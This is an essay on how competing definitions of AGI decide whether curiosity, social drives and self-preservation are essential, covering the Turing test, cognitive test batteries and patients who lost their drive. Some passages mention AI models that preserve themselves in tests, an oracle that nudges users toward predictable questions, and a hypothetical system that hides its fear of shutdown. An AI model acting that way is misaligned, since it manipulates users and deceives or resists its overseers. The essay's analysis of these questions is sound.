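# How the definition of AGI changes which drives count as essential

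## What a drive is and what makes one essential

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability, unlike one that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. Most researchers would accept that description, but they disagree about exactly what such a system must be able to do. They also disagree about whether it would need anything like human motivation, such as curiosity about the world, concern for other people, or a wish to go on existing. The second disagreement depends heavily on the first, because what a system needs depends on what it has to do.

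An "oracle" is a system that answers any question well, in any field, but does nothing unless someone asks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, treats oracles as possible in theory because high cognitive ability can exist without planning or the pursuit of long-term goals. On that view, an oracle might well be an AGI, with nothing essential missing. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for results), has a different idea of intelligence. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him about language models in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and said that without goals there is only "a behaving system". Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next piece of text. Sutton did not count this as a goal, because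 predicting the text does nothing to influence it.

Both sides could agree about every answer the oracle gives and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they are applying different tests. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) reports that the term first meant an autonomous computer that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged behind, many in the field narrowed it to what a person can do at a computer, and then to the economically valuable part of that. The oracle fails the original definition, since it has no hands and never acts unprompted. It probably also fails the definition in OpenAI's charter, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) quotes as requiring "highly autonomous systems". In the same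 article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists. If she is right, no drive can be essential to general intelligence, though one could still be essential for passing a particular test.

The oracle may also be less passive than it looks. *From AGI to ASI* points out that a question-answering machine in lasting contact with the world is already a limited kind of agent, whose actions are its text outputs. If its training rewards accurate prediction, it has an implicit incentive to make the future easier to predict, for instance by nudging users towards questions with predictable answers. So knowing that the system does nothing unless asked doesn't tell us what it is aiming at when it answers.

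### The terms

A criterion is the test or definition that a system must meet to count as an AGI. Which drives are essential depends on the criterion, much as a learner driver needs to know how to use a clutch only if the driving test is in a manual car.

A drive is something that motivates a person, animal or machine in itself, not as a means to something else. Hunger is the standard example. According to drive theory in psychology, as *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) recounts it, a bodily need puts an organism into a state of arousal that moves it to satisfy the need. The term has a more technical meaning for learning machines. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the system's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is the reward, and a drive is a built-in part of it.

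An instrumental goal is something a system pursues only because it helps to achieve something else. For example, someone buys a train ticket only to get to another town. Drives and instrumental goals can produce exactly the same behaviour, which causes much of the confusion between them. One person might read a history of Lisbon because it interests her, and another might read it to pass an exam. Only the first shows curiosity, the drive to seek new information or better predictions for their own sake.

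Self-preservation, acting to continue existing or operating, can also come from either source. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) discusses tests in which AI models behaved as if to preserve themselves. It concludes that such behaviour can appear as a side effect of pursuing ordinary goals, and that none of the tests demonstrates a survival drive comparable to an animal's.

A skill, unlike a drive, is something a system can do, whether or not anything moves the system to do it. Social skill is the ability to understand and deal with people, while social drives are concerns such as sympathy, guilt, status-seeking and the wish for approval. A good poker player can use social skill to read opponents' faces and win while having very little sympathy or guilt.

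Intrinsic reward is the engineer's version of curiosity: a training signal that a program computes from the learner's own novelty, surprise or progress, and not from its success at a task that others have set. Designers commonly add it to the ordinary task reward:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta \, r_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the intrinsic part counts. At zero the learner has no curiosity in this sense, and at a very high value it may neglect the task altogether. A common choice for the intrinsic term is the error in the system's predictions of what it will observe next. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* describes this choice as limited. One limitation is that a screen of random static never becomes predictable, so a learner rewarded for error alone could watch it forever. If the reward tracks *improvement* in prediction instead, the static soon stops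 producing reward.

### Byrnes's three categories

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of AGI that works on the same principles as the brain, has sorted possible innate drives by whether an AGI would need them. He divides the brain into two parts. More than 90% of it by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless at first and are shaped by experience. The rest, roughly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn from scratch, and one of its jobs is to send rewards to the part that does. Innate drives are in this smaller part. A wish to get out of debt is not an innate drive, because the brainstem has no concept of debt; the wish comes from innate drives and what a person has learned about money. Anyone who builds an AGI on this plan has to decide what to put in the smaller part.

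Category A contains the drives without which general intelligence cannot develop. Category B contains everything else in the normal human set, including the social instincts behind love, guilt and loyalty, as well as disgust, awe, hunger, pain and the fear of spiders. Category C is open-ended because a programmer can reward anything. It includes drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance or to invent a better solar cell. Byrnes expects future AGIs to have the A drives because they will not work without them. He also expects them to have some C drives by default, because a researcher who wants a money-making system will naturally reward it for making money. He expects them to have B drives only if someone works out how the brain implements those drives and then persuades developers to include them.

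Byrnes's list for Category A is short, with a question mark against every entry. The first entry is curiosity, which he thinks is needed early in training, though designers could probably turn it off later. A system that knows nothing has not yet learned that looking for new information is useful, so it needs a drive to look. An AGI that already understands the world and is trying to invent a solar cell has learned this and will look anyway.

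The next candidate is a drive to attend to particular things, such as people, language and technology. Without it, a curious system might spend forever finding deeper and deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. The human brainstem forces attention onto faces, and Byrnes strongly suspects something similar happens with speech. His last candidate, which is vaguer, is signals that help set up the architecture of the learning part. He says he may have missed others.

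Social drives are in B, largely because some people who lack many of them are still highly capable. Self-preservation is not listed by name, but B also includes hunger and pain, which help keep an animal alive.

### Taking a drive away

"Needed for general intelligence" is incomplete without a criterion for general intelligence. Byrnes uses a practical one: we would call a machine an AGI without hesitating if it could do what capable people do. A different criterion may move the line between A and B. A removal test locates the line by taking a drive away, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the system still meets the criterion. If it doesn't, the drive is essential for that criterion, but not necessarily for others.

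*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), a July preprint by a single author at a New Delhi law firm, uses a rule of this kind. Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information. A property then counts as necessary only if a system without it would fail to meet that definition across "some non-trivial class of domains". A drive can qualify fairly easily under this rule, since a system could manage without it in nearly every domain and still fail. Bakshi wants the rule because humans are the only general intelligence available for study, which makes it hard to separate what any such system would require from what people merely happen to have.

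Bakshi admits that the rule is harder to apply than to state. The paper ends with twenty-three requirements, and Bakshi analyses six in full and lists the other seventeen in an appendix as candidates. Curiosity is in the appendix. Bakshi describes the version based on improving predictions, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, but leaves it "not resolved" whether general intelligence needs this kind of curiosity or whether it is one of many mechanisms for getting a system to explore. The entry on social intelligence, which is about the skill of modelling other minds, also ends as an open question. So does the entry on continuity of identity, the closest candidate in the appendix to self-preservation. Bakshi considers whether a system must form its own goals to be among the most contested questions in the field.

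This seems to conflict with the paper's appendix, which opens by saying that all seventeen candidates satisfy the criteria, including necessity, "as conceptual claims". It seems best to read the list as proposing that curiosity is essential, without establishing it. The remark about other mechanisms is still useful. Removing curiosity won't stop a system from exploring if something else can do the exploring, so the test has to allow for substitutes.

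The definition also has to specify where the system ends. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) note that motivation is widely accepted as an integral part of intelligence, an acceptance they trace to the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. But they observe that even in advanced deep-learning systems, motivation is "transferred out of the AI system and into the user/trainer". The trainer decides what is worth learning and the user decides what is worth asking. Chai and Railton (2026) similarly say in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still set most of the goals. For example, a passenger names the destination, and the driverless taxi works out how to get there. According to *Artificial Id* (2026), in agents built on large general-purpose models, machinery outside the model manages the agent's objectives and when it stops.

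The oracle lacks curiosity only if the system is defined as the machine alone. If the system also includes the person using the machine, that person supplies plenty of curiosity. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that any feasible AGI will be a composite with humans in the loop. Some criteria let the machine rely on a person's curiosity, as an exam does when the examiner sets the questions, but a criterion that requires work without human direction rules this out.

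Borrowed motivation may limit how intelligent a system becomes. Chai and Railton see acting in the world as a core way of becoming more intelligent, because every action tests an expectation. They cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. This is decent evidence for letting a system find its own methods, but weaker evidence for letting it choose its own goals, because AlphaZero's designers gave it the goal of winning.

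*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) takes a position between these. It argues that a system needs some motivation, because achieving goals requires ranking outcomes as better or worse, but that it doesn't need a living body. It treats staying alive as just one task hard enough to require intelligence. If that is right, the remaining question for many criteria is which drives a system needs and whether any of them must be human.

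Dietrich and colleagues complain that people seldom ask this question explicitly and that the answers tend to be vague and contentious. They also have a moral reason for wanting it asked. A machine with a human-like psychology could suffer and would probably fear death, so a designer who wrongly treats all human drives as essential may create a being that can be harmed, for no gain in ability. The only human-like motive they recommend is to be a team player, because they want AI systems to work *with* people.

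### Five grades of need

A yes-or-no removal test misses important distinctions. In Byrnes's account, curiosity is indispensable at one stage but may be unnecessary at the next, and a taxi can look after itself without a drive to survive. The five grades below were devised for this comparison and do not come from the literature.

| Grade | When a drive gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the criterion | The definition requires the drive, so a system without it fails whatever else it can do | Curiosity, if only systems that explore for exploration's sake count as AGI |
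| Needed in training | The finished system could pass without the drive, but training would not have produced that system without it | Curiosity, on Byrnes's account of a system that learns from scratch |
| Needed only as a means | The system must behave as if it had the drive, and an instrumental goal is enough | Self-preservation, in a driverless taxi that keeps its battery charged so that it can deliver its passenger |
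| Needed only in appearance | The judges must see signs of the drive, whatever produces them | Sympathy, in a machine that has to pass for a kind stranger in a written chat |
| Not needed | The system passes without the drive or any imitation of it | The wish for approval, in a system sitting a paper of logic puzzles |

Each of the seven criteria that follow receives three grades, one each for curiosity, the social drives and self-preservation.

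Some of these grades are easier to overturn with evidence than others. Only a change of definition, not an experiment, can overturn "built into the criterion". "Needed in training" is the easiest to overturn, because it is a claim about known ways of building a system, and a new method may not need the drive. In arguing for curiosity, Byrnes assumes a learner that begins with nothing. A language model begins with a vast amount of human writing, much of it by curious people, and a system trained on their findings may not need the drive that led to them.

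## Passing as human in conversation: the Turing test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with one based on an "imitation game". His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* describes an interrogator who sits apart from a man and a woman, types questions to them and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

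Researchers now usually run a simpler version, in which a person and a machine both claim to be human. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance at picking the person. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular individuals, points out that this figure was a prediction, not the pass mark.

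The Turing test is undemanding by today's standards. Erika Johnson reports that a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, which declares that AGI has been achieved, puts the test on the lowest of three tiers of evidence. But human drives seem more necessary for passing it than for meeting most other criteria, because the machine has to resemble a human, not just match one in ability.

One of Turing's rules matters a great deal for drives. The witnesses (the two players who answer the questions) may brag about their charms, strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations" and so has only their answers to judge by.

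### Turing on feelings, rewards and initiative

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. He said no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fuse or be warmed by flattery. It could only "artificially signal" such feelings, and he called that signalling "an easy contrivance". Grief at fused valves is close to self-preservation, and warmth at flattery is close to the wish for approval, so Jefferson had already distinguished having a drive from displaying it.

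Turing replied that if only the feeling itself counts, nobody can know that a machine or another person thinks without being that machine or person. People avoid this problem through a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He compared the game to an oral examination, in which follow-up questions show whether a student understands a sonnet or has merely memorised it. Such questions are a good test of understanding, because a student who doesn't understand will eventually give a bad answer. They are less reliable for feeling, since someone could understand grief perfectly and answer every question well without feeling any.

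Turing's own plan for building the machine did involve rewards. He estimated that programming an adult mind might take sixty people fifty years, and suggested programming a child's mind instead and educating it. A punishment signal would make the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal would make them more likely to. He added that "these definitions do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine." He had taught one such "child machine" a few things, but considered his teaching method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

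Turing also thought that rewards and punishments could do only part of the teaching. If a pupil learns from nothing else, the amount of information he receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. Most of the teaching would have to go through "unemotional" channels, such as instructions in a symbolic language.

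A built-in reward for pleasing a teacher is a drive in the engineer's sense, and a minimal form of the wish for approval. But Turing proposed it to save labour, and he never claimed that a machine without it would fail the test.

In "Intelligent Machinery", his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing held that intelligence requires initiative as well as discipline, by which he meant the exact execution of orders. This may sound like a demand for inner motivation, but he defined initiative only as whatever intelligence needs beyond discipline, and he expected research on it to be largely about search, that is, trying possibilities until one works. The 1950 paper describes intelligent behaviour as a rather slight departure from completely disciplined computation, and it recommends giving a learning machine a random element. Turing's example is the search for a number between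 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine that picks numbers at random will eventually find the answer, 81, and needs no curiosity to do so.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

For decades, nobody could say much about which drives a machine that passed the Turing test would have, because no machine had passed. That changed with an experiment by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen, whose first results came out in March 2025. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), they recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant took part in eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to exchange short messages with a person and a machine for up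 to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human and gave a reason.

The machines were three large language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Each language model received a prompt with basic information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

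| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The two rows for GPT-4.5 are the informative comparison for the question of drives. The same trained model, with whatever drives its training had given it, scored 36% in one and 73% in the other. The only difference was a description of how to come across, so changing how the model presented itself was enough to double the score.

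Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed the witness's social and emotional side (opinions, feelings, humour, experiences) in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had expected. When explaining their verdicts, interrogators most often cited the witness's style of language (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and many reported only a gut feeling.

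Yet questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways of identifying the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models' training text is full of people describing what it's like to be in love or to feel the wind on their faces. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few tried either, and those who did may have been better interrogators to begin with.

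Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI. Jones and Bergen attribute this to interrogators comparing each witness with their own ideas of what people and machines are like. If so, the signs that a machine must show will change as those ideas change. For example, kindness will no longer be evidence that a witness is human once everyone expects chatbots to be kind.

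Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute conversations and 205 new Prolific participants. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59% of games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

*Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that in a spoken version of the test, no system came across as human more than 38% of the time, compared with 87% for human speakers in English and 70% in Chinese. These scores aren't directly comparable with Jones and Bergen's because they don't come from side-by-side contests. But they suggest that passing is considerably easier in writing, where a system doesn't have to sound amused or frightened.

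### Having a drive and displaying it

There is a reasonable case that a machine needs human drives to pass the Turing test. Jones and Bergen conclude that intelligence alone no longer makes a witness convincingly human, and interrogators look for personality and emotion. People express both without effort because they care what others think of them and fear death. An engineer who wanted a machine to talk the same way might expect to have to build in the same drives.

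To see where this goes wrong, suppose the interrogator asks two systems, "Are you afraid of being switched off?" Staying in operation is part of the first system's reward, so it has a real drive to keep running, which can count as fear here. The second system was trained only to predict text, with no reward for staying in operation.

If the first system honestly answers yes, it loses the game, because people don't have off switches. A human witness would probably be puzzled or make a joke, and might add that dying is scary. So the first system has to hide its fear and type something like "lol i'm not a lamp. dying tho, yeah". The second system has no fear to hide, and it can type the same words because it has learned from many examples how people respond to odd questions.

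The interrogator might then ask when the witness last thought it was going to die. Both systems would have to invent an answer, perhaps a near miss on a bicycle. The first system fears shutdown commands, but that fear would help it very little in inventing such a story. Giving both systems a chance to act would separate them, for example by sending a shutdown command that each could block but had no reason to block except fear, but Turing's rules exclude such a test.

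A defender of drives could answer that the second system won't be able to keep this up. Fear shows even when nobody has asked about it. A frightened person changes the subject or laughs too quickly. To get all of that right, the system would need an internal state that tracks what a frightened person would say next, and perhaps that state deserves to be called fear. This is a serious argument about feelings that conversation can't settle, but it is a weaker argument about drives. A novelist needs a detailed grasp of terror to keep a character terrified for four hundred pages, but is motivated by the wish to get the book right. Similarly, the second system's model of fear affects which words it produces without making it aim at its own survival.

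### Block's lookup table

Turing took Jefferson's "easy contrivance" to mean something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet. The philosopher Ned Block extended this idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which describes a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour, all written out beforehand by programmers. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies are sensible because people thought of them, but the machine only looks them up. Block concluded that sensible conversation doesn't by itself amount to intelligence. The machine would also pass the Turing test without any drives, because looking up replies doesn't require them.

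The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber develops this reply in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). The size of the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If the interrogator has $k$ sensible things to say at each turn and takes $n$ turns, the table needs about

$$N = k^n$$

entries. Let $k$ be 1,000, which is surely far too low. Jones and Bergen's five-minute conversations had a median of eight messages, about four of them from the interrogator, so $N$ is $10^{12}$. A large data centre could store that many short replies. Their fifteen-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages, which makes $N$ about $10^{33}$. An hour at the same pace gives about $10^{132}$, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. So any real machine that passes a long test must be working out its replies in some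 more economical way.

Block anticipated this objection and answered that his argument needs the table to be only logically possible, not practical. That is enough to show that the test's definition includes no drive, but not that a machine someone could build would pass without one, since the efficient way of producing replies might involve drives. Language models are much better evidence on that question than the table.

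### Months of acquaintance

Fifteen minutes is still a short time to get to know somebody. A machine without social drives might pass a test of that length but be found out by someone who wrote to it for six months.

There is only weak evidence that longer conversations make it harder for a model to pass as human. Against Prolific interrogators, LLaMa-3.1 with its persona won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the fifteen-minute ones, but each group had only about 150 games, so the drop could be due to chance. In the fifteen-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more to future work.

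Shared background may help people spot machines more than extra time does. The undergraduates, who could ask fellow students about campus lunch spots and the latest slang, were better at spotting each machine, but GPT-4.5 with its persona still fooled them in most games.

Over months, the interrogator would also develop a history with the witness, so a machine would have to remember the name of the interrogator's sister and stay upset for a believable time after a quarrel. Turing recognized this kind of difficulty when he admitted that a machine's inability to enjoy things like strawberries and cream would get in the way of friendship with people, though he thought it would be idiotic to make one enjoy them.

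Most of these new demands are on memory and consistency, which are abilities rather than drives. A long friendship normally gives people better evidence of each other's motives, largely because friends make sacrifices for each other, such as lending money or turning up at the hospital. A friend who exists only as text can promise to do these things, but under Turing's rules the interrogator can't check. Months of typing would therefore make the display harder to keep up without testing for the drive itself. It is possible that only a machine with the drive could keep up the display for that long, but nobody has run the experiment.

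Some researchers are already building models of particular people, and a judge who knew the person could interview the model. According to *Who are you?*, most studies of such models check whether they match the person's survey answers or decisions in games. A close match would show that the model can predict what the person cares about, but not whether the model cares about any of it.

### The three grades

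**Curiosity** is not needed, because the interrogator asks the questions. The witness in Turing's sample dialogue declines to write a sonnet, does a sum, solves a chess problem and never asks anything back. Training doesn't seem to require curiosity either, since language models learn mainly from text people have already written, and three of them passed the test with a persona. In a friendship of several months, the grade would probably rise to "needed only in appearance", because it would seem strange if a friend never asked how an interview went.

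**Social drives are needed only in appearance**, though training raises a doubt. Developers commonly train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes approval part of the reward and so, in the engineer's sense, a drive. If no machine could pass without that stage, the grade should be "needed in training". Jones and Bergen didn't test a model that had skipped it. But the stage may not be necessary, since it mostly teaches a model to act like a helpful assistant, and GPT-4.5 did badly without a persona prompt instructing it to act like someone else.

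**Self-preservation is needed only in appearance.** The machine must be able to talk like a person who will die one day and would prefer not to. Expressing a fear of being switched off would reveal that it is a machine. It also doesn't have to keep running after the conversation ends. GPT-4.5 had gone out of service before the longer test began, and its 73% result still stands.

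## Matching an educated adult on cognitive tests

Psychologists measure human intelligence by setting problems, counting the right answers and comparing the total with other people's totals. If researchers treat machines the same way, an AGI is any system that does as well as a capable adult across the whole range of mental abilities. Unlike the Turing test, this standard doesn't require a machine to resemble a person, so a system could meet it even if it seemed odd in conversation.

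*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that does at least as well as a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. The paper's list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many different tests and working out statistically which scores rise and fall together.

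The list has ten areas worth 10% each, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Area | What a system has to do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Know common sense, science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
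| Reading and writing | Understand and produce text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solve unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Hold information in mind and change it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keep what it has recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall knowledge fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
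| Visual processing | Interpret and generate images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Work with speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are a year old and don't describe the newest models, though *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses them for its frontier model. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and doubts that a system that can't retain new information could be generally intelligent, whatever its total score. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. The weights matter less for the question of drives, because the pass mark is 100% and a drive would therefore be essential if even one task required it.

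### Motivation in the list of abilities

None of the ten areas measures motivation, which was already missing from the theory of human intelligence they are based on. *A minimal dynamical model* reports that a list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has sixteen broad abilities, including smell and touch, but no motives. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the six physical or sensory abilities.

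Someone else supplies the goal even in the few tasks that sound as though they might need a drive. Planning means devising steps towards a goal set by the examiner. In the sample question, the traveller has fourteen days for three cities and has to meet a friend in Bucharest on certain dates. Another task requires a system to apply a user's preferences "unprompted over time". A user who has once asked for British spelling shouldn't have to ask for it again, but she still has to ask the system to write a letter.

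The Wisconsin card sorting test, worth one point, is the closest thing to a test of curiosity. A candidate sorts cards without knowing the rule, which might be to match them by colour or by shape, and the examiner says only whether each choice is right. The candidate has to explore to find the rule, but a program could do this without curiosity by trying each possible rule in turn.

Several of the tasks involve social skill. One reasoning question describes a shopper, Mary, who picks up a can of crisps with mould inside, and asks whether she is likely to know about the mould. Hendrycks and colleagues also count recognising emotions in faces, and they place "cognitive empathy", or understanding what others feel, under common sense. A con artist could do well on all of these tasks, since none requires the candidate to care whether Mary eats the crisps.

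In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues separately define a "self-sustaining AI" as one that can operate indefinitely without help, acquire resources and defend its existence. They say it could arrive before or after AGI, so a system could meet their definition of AGI without being able to keep itself running.

Google DeepMind's framework also concentrates on abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology and neuroscience to compare AI systems with human cognition in ten categories, including learning, problem solving and social cognition. Social cognition covers interpreting social information and responding appropriately in social situations. This goes somewhat further than answering a question about Mary, because the system has to behave appropriately as well as understand, but it is still a skill and not a drive.

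The category of attention means focusing on what matters. In an exam, the instructions settle what matters, so a system may not need a motive to determine it. Without instructions, something else has to, and Byrnes suspected that a learner starting from nothing would need a drive to attend to people and language. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the framework along with a public competition to build its tests, so the framework's practical demands will depend partly on what the entrants build.

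### Is it enough to answer when asked?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, points out that this kind of definition leaves out autonomous agency without stating whether performance in response to prompts is enough. If it is, an oracle that never does anything unasked can meet the definition. If a system also has to start work on its own, something must move it to start.

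In their *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) think that answering questions is enough for human-level intelligence. They treat passing the Turing test as the lowest tier of evidence. According to Johnson, the next tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models have reached it. Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher bar by requiring mastery of every area. Chen and colleagues reply to such demands that no individual person can do everything either.

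Chen and colleagues accept that current models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted", and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start a task. But they argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy", and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi. Will Conner, a reader, quotes this passage of the commentary in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* By his account, they add that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't part of intelligence.

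Conner, who says he is no expert, finds this reply too hasty. He thinks it's plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and he doesn't see how the reply addresses this. The comparison with Delphi seems to persuade only people who already accept that an oracle could be generally intelligent. Sutton, who considers having a goal the essence of intelligence, would deny that.

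Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out that the commentary defines AGI by human abilities, since a system has to manage nearly every cognitive task that people can, yet it goes on to dismiss the requirement for a body as biased towards humans. A similar problem arises with goals. Deciding what is worth working on is a cognitive task that people do all the time. If it counts among the tasks in the definition, a system that can't do it has a gap.

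A system can choose research questions on request. If a user asks an oracle which questions in marine biology most deserve a year's work, it can give a ranked list with reasons. The oracle would then have shown the judgement needed to choose the work, though it would still lack any tendency to begin it. A cognitive test can measure that judgement without measuring the tendency.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus defend a stricter standard. They argue that the original idea of AGI included autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, and that recent claims of success depend on weakening that idea. They write that current models lack persistent goals and rely on people to formulate tasks and to check and correct the results. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which doesn't require autonomous, goal-directed behaviour. Both papers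 hold that AGI hasn't arrived, but they disagree about whether a system without goals of its own could qualify. Even under the stricter standard, a persistent goal could come from a user and have nothing to do with curiosity, other people or survival.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back, partly because they were thinking about the consequences of being wrong, while the models tended to answer confidently. Perhaps a candidate that minds being wrong makes fewer things up, in which case motivation could raise its score. Hendrycks and colleagues' scale gives four points for avoiding invention, and GPT-5 got none of them. Still, an engineer could penalise confident errors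 in training, which would encourage caution without giving the system any of the three drives.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour, so he would reject this approach. He suggests that intelligence might be an inner state that involves "an impulse to produce and resolve doubt", which is close to curiosity. Under that definition, AGI would require something like curiosity, and no exam result could show that a system had it.

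### Patients who act only when prompted

Some people with brain damage behave rather like the oracle. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) describes a syndrome that follows damage to the basal ganglia, groups of cells deep in the brain involved in movement and motivation. Patients lose much of their spontaneous thought and action, and typically say their minds are empty when nothing is stimulating them. Outside stimulation can fully restore normal responses.

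*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes two men who lost their motivation after small strokes. One, a retired police officer, made no plans and showed no concern for his relatives or himself. He never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating. The other, a professor who used to start work at three in the morning, would sit silent and motionless in front of his neurologist until he was asked a question, then usually give a short, appropriate answer. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about while he waited, he said he had been thinking of nothing.

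The professor's intellectual functioning was still high and his memory was intact, and he occasionally managed some of his teaching by routine. The officer's results were also normal, except on tests of frontal lobe function. Both men did badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, and the professor failed to find the first rule in fifty attempts.

The same paper retells the case of a young woman with carbon monoxide poisoning. Her parents found her badly sunburnt on a beach, where she had stayed in the same spot for hours while the shade of her umbrella moved away. These patients seem to lose far more than curiosity, including concern for their families and the ordinary habits of looking after themselves. Their cases are about as close as human medicine comes to a removal test for all three drives at once.

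Other patients have also kept their intellect after losing their drive. Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984), in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, found normal intellectual capacities in three patients, and Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues found preserved intellectual function in eight. But Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, note that the syndrome often comes with poor executive function, which includes planning and switching between rules. They followed a kitchen assistant, LD, who lost his drive at 26 after a heroin overdose stopped his heart.

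| Test | Normal average | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (completing visual patterns) | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Words produced for a given letter | 16 | 3 | 9 |
| Categories found in card sorting | 5 | 2 | 3 |

At 15 months, LD had very little drive, but his reasoning about patterns was almost exactly average. His verbal score was low, but he had only eight years of schooling, and Riveros and colleagues give no score from before the overdose. The changes between the two tests are more informative. His ratings for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%, and he began choosing films and going shopping, but his cognitive problems mostly remained. If lack of drive had been holding his scores down, they should have risen much further when his drive came back.

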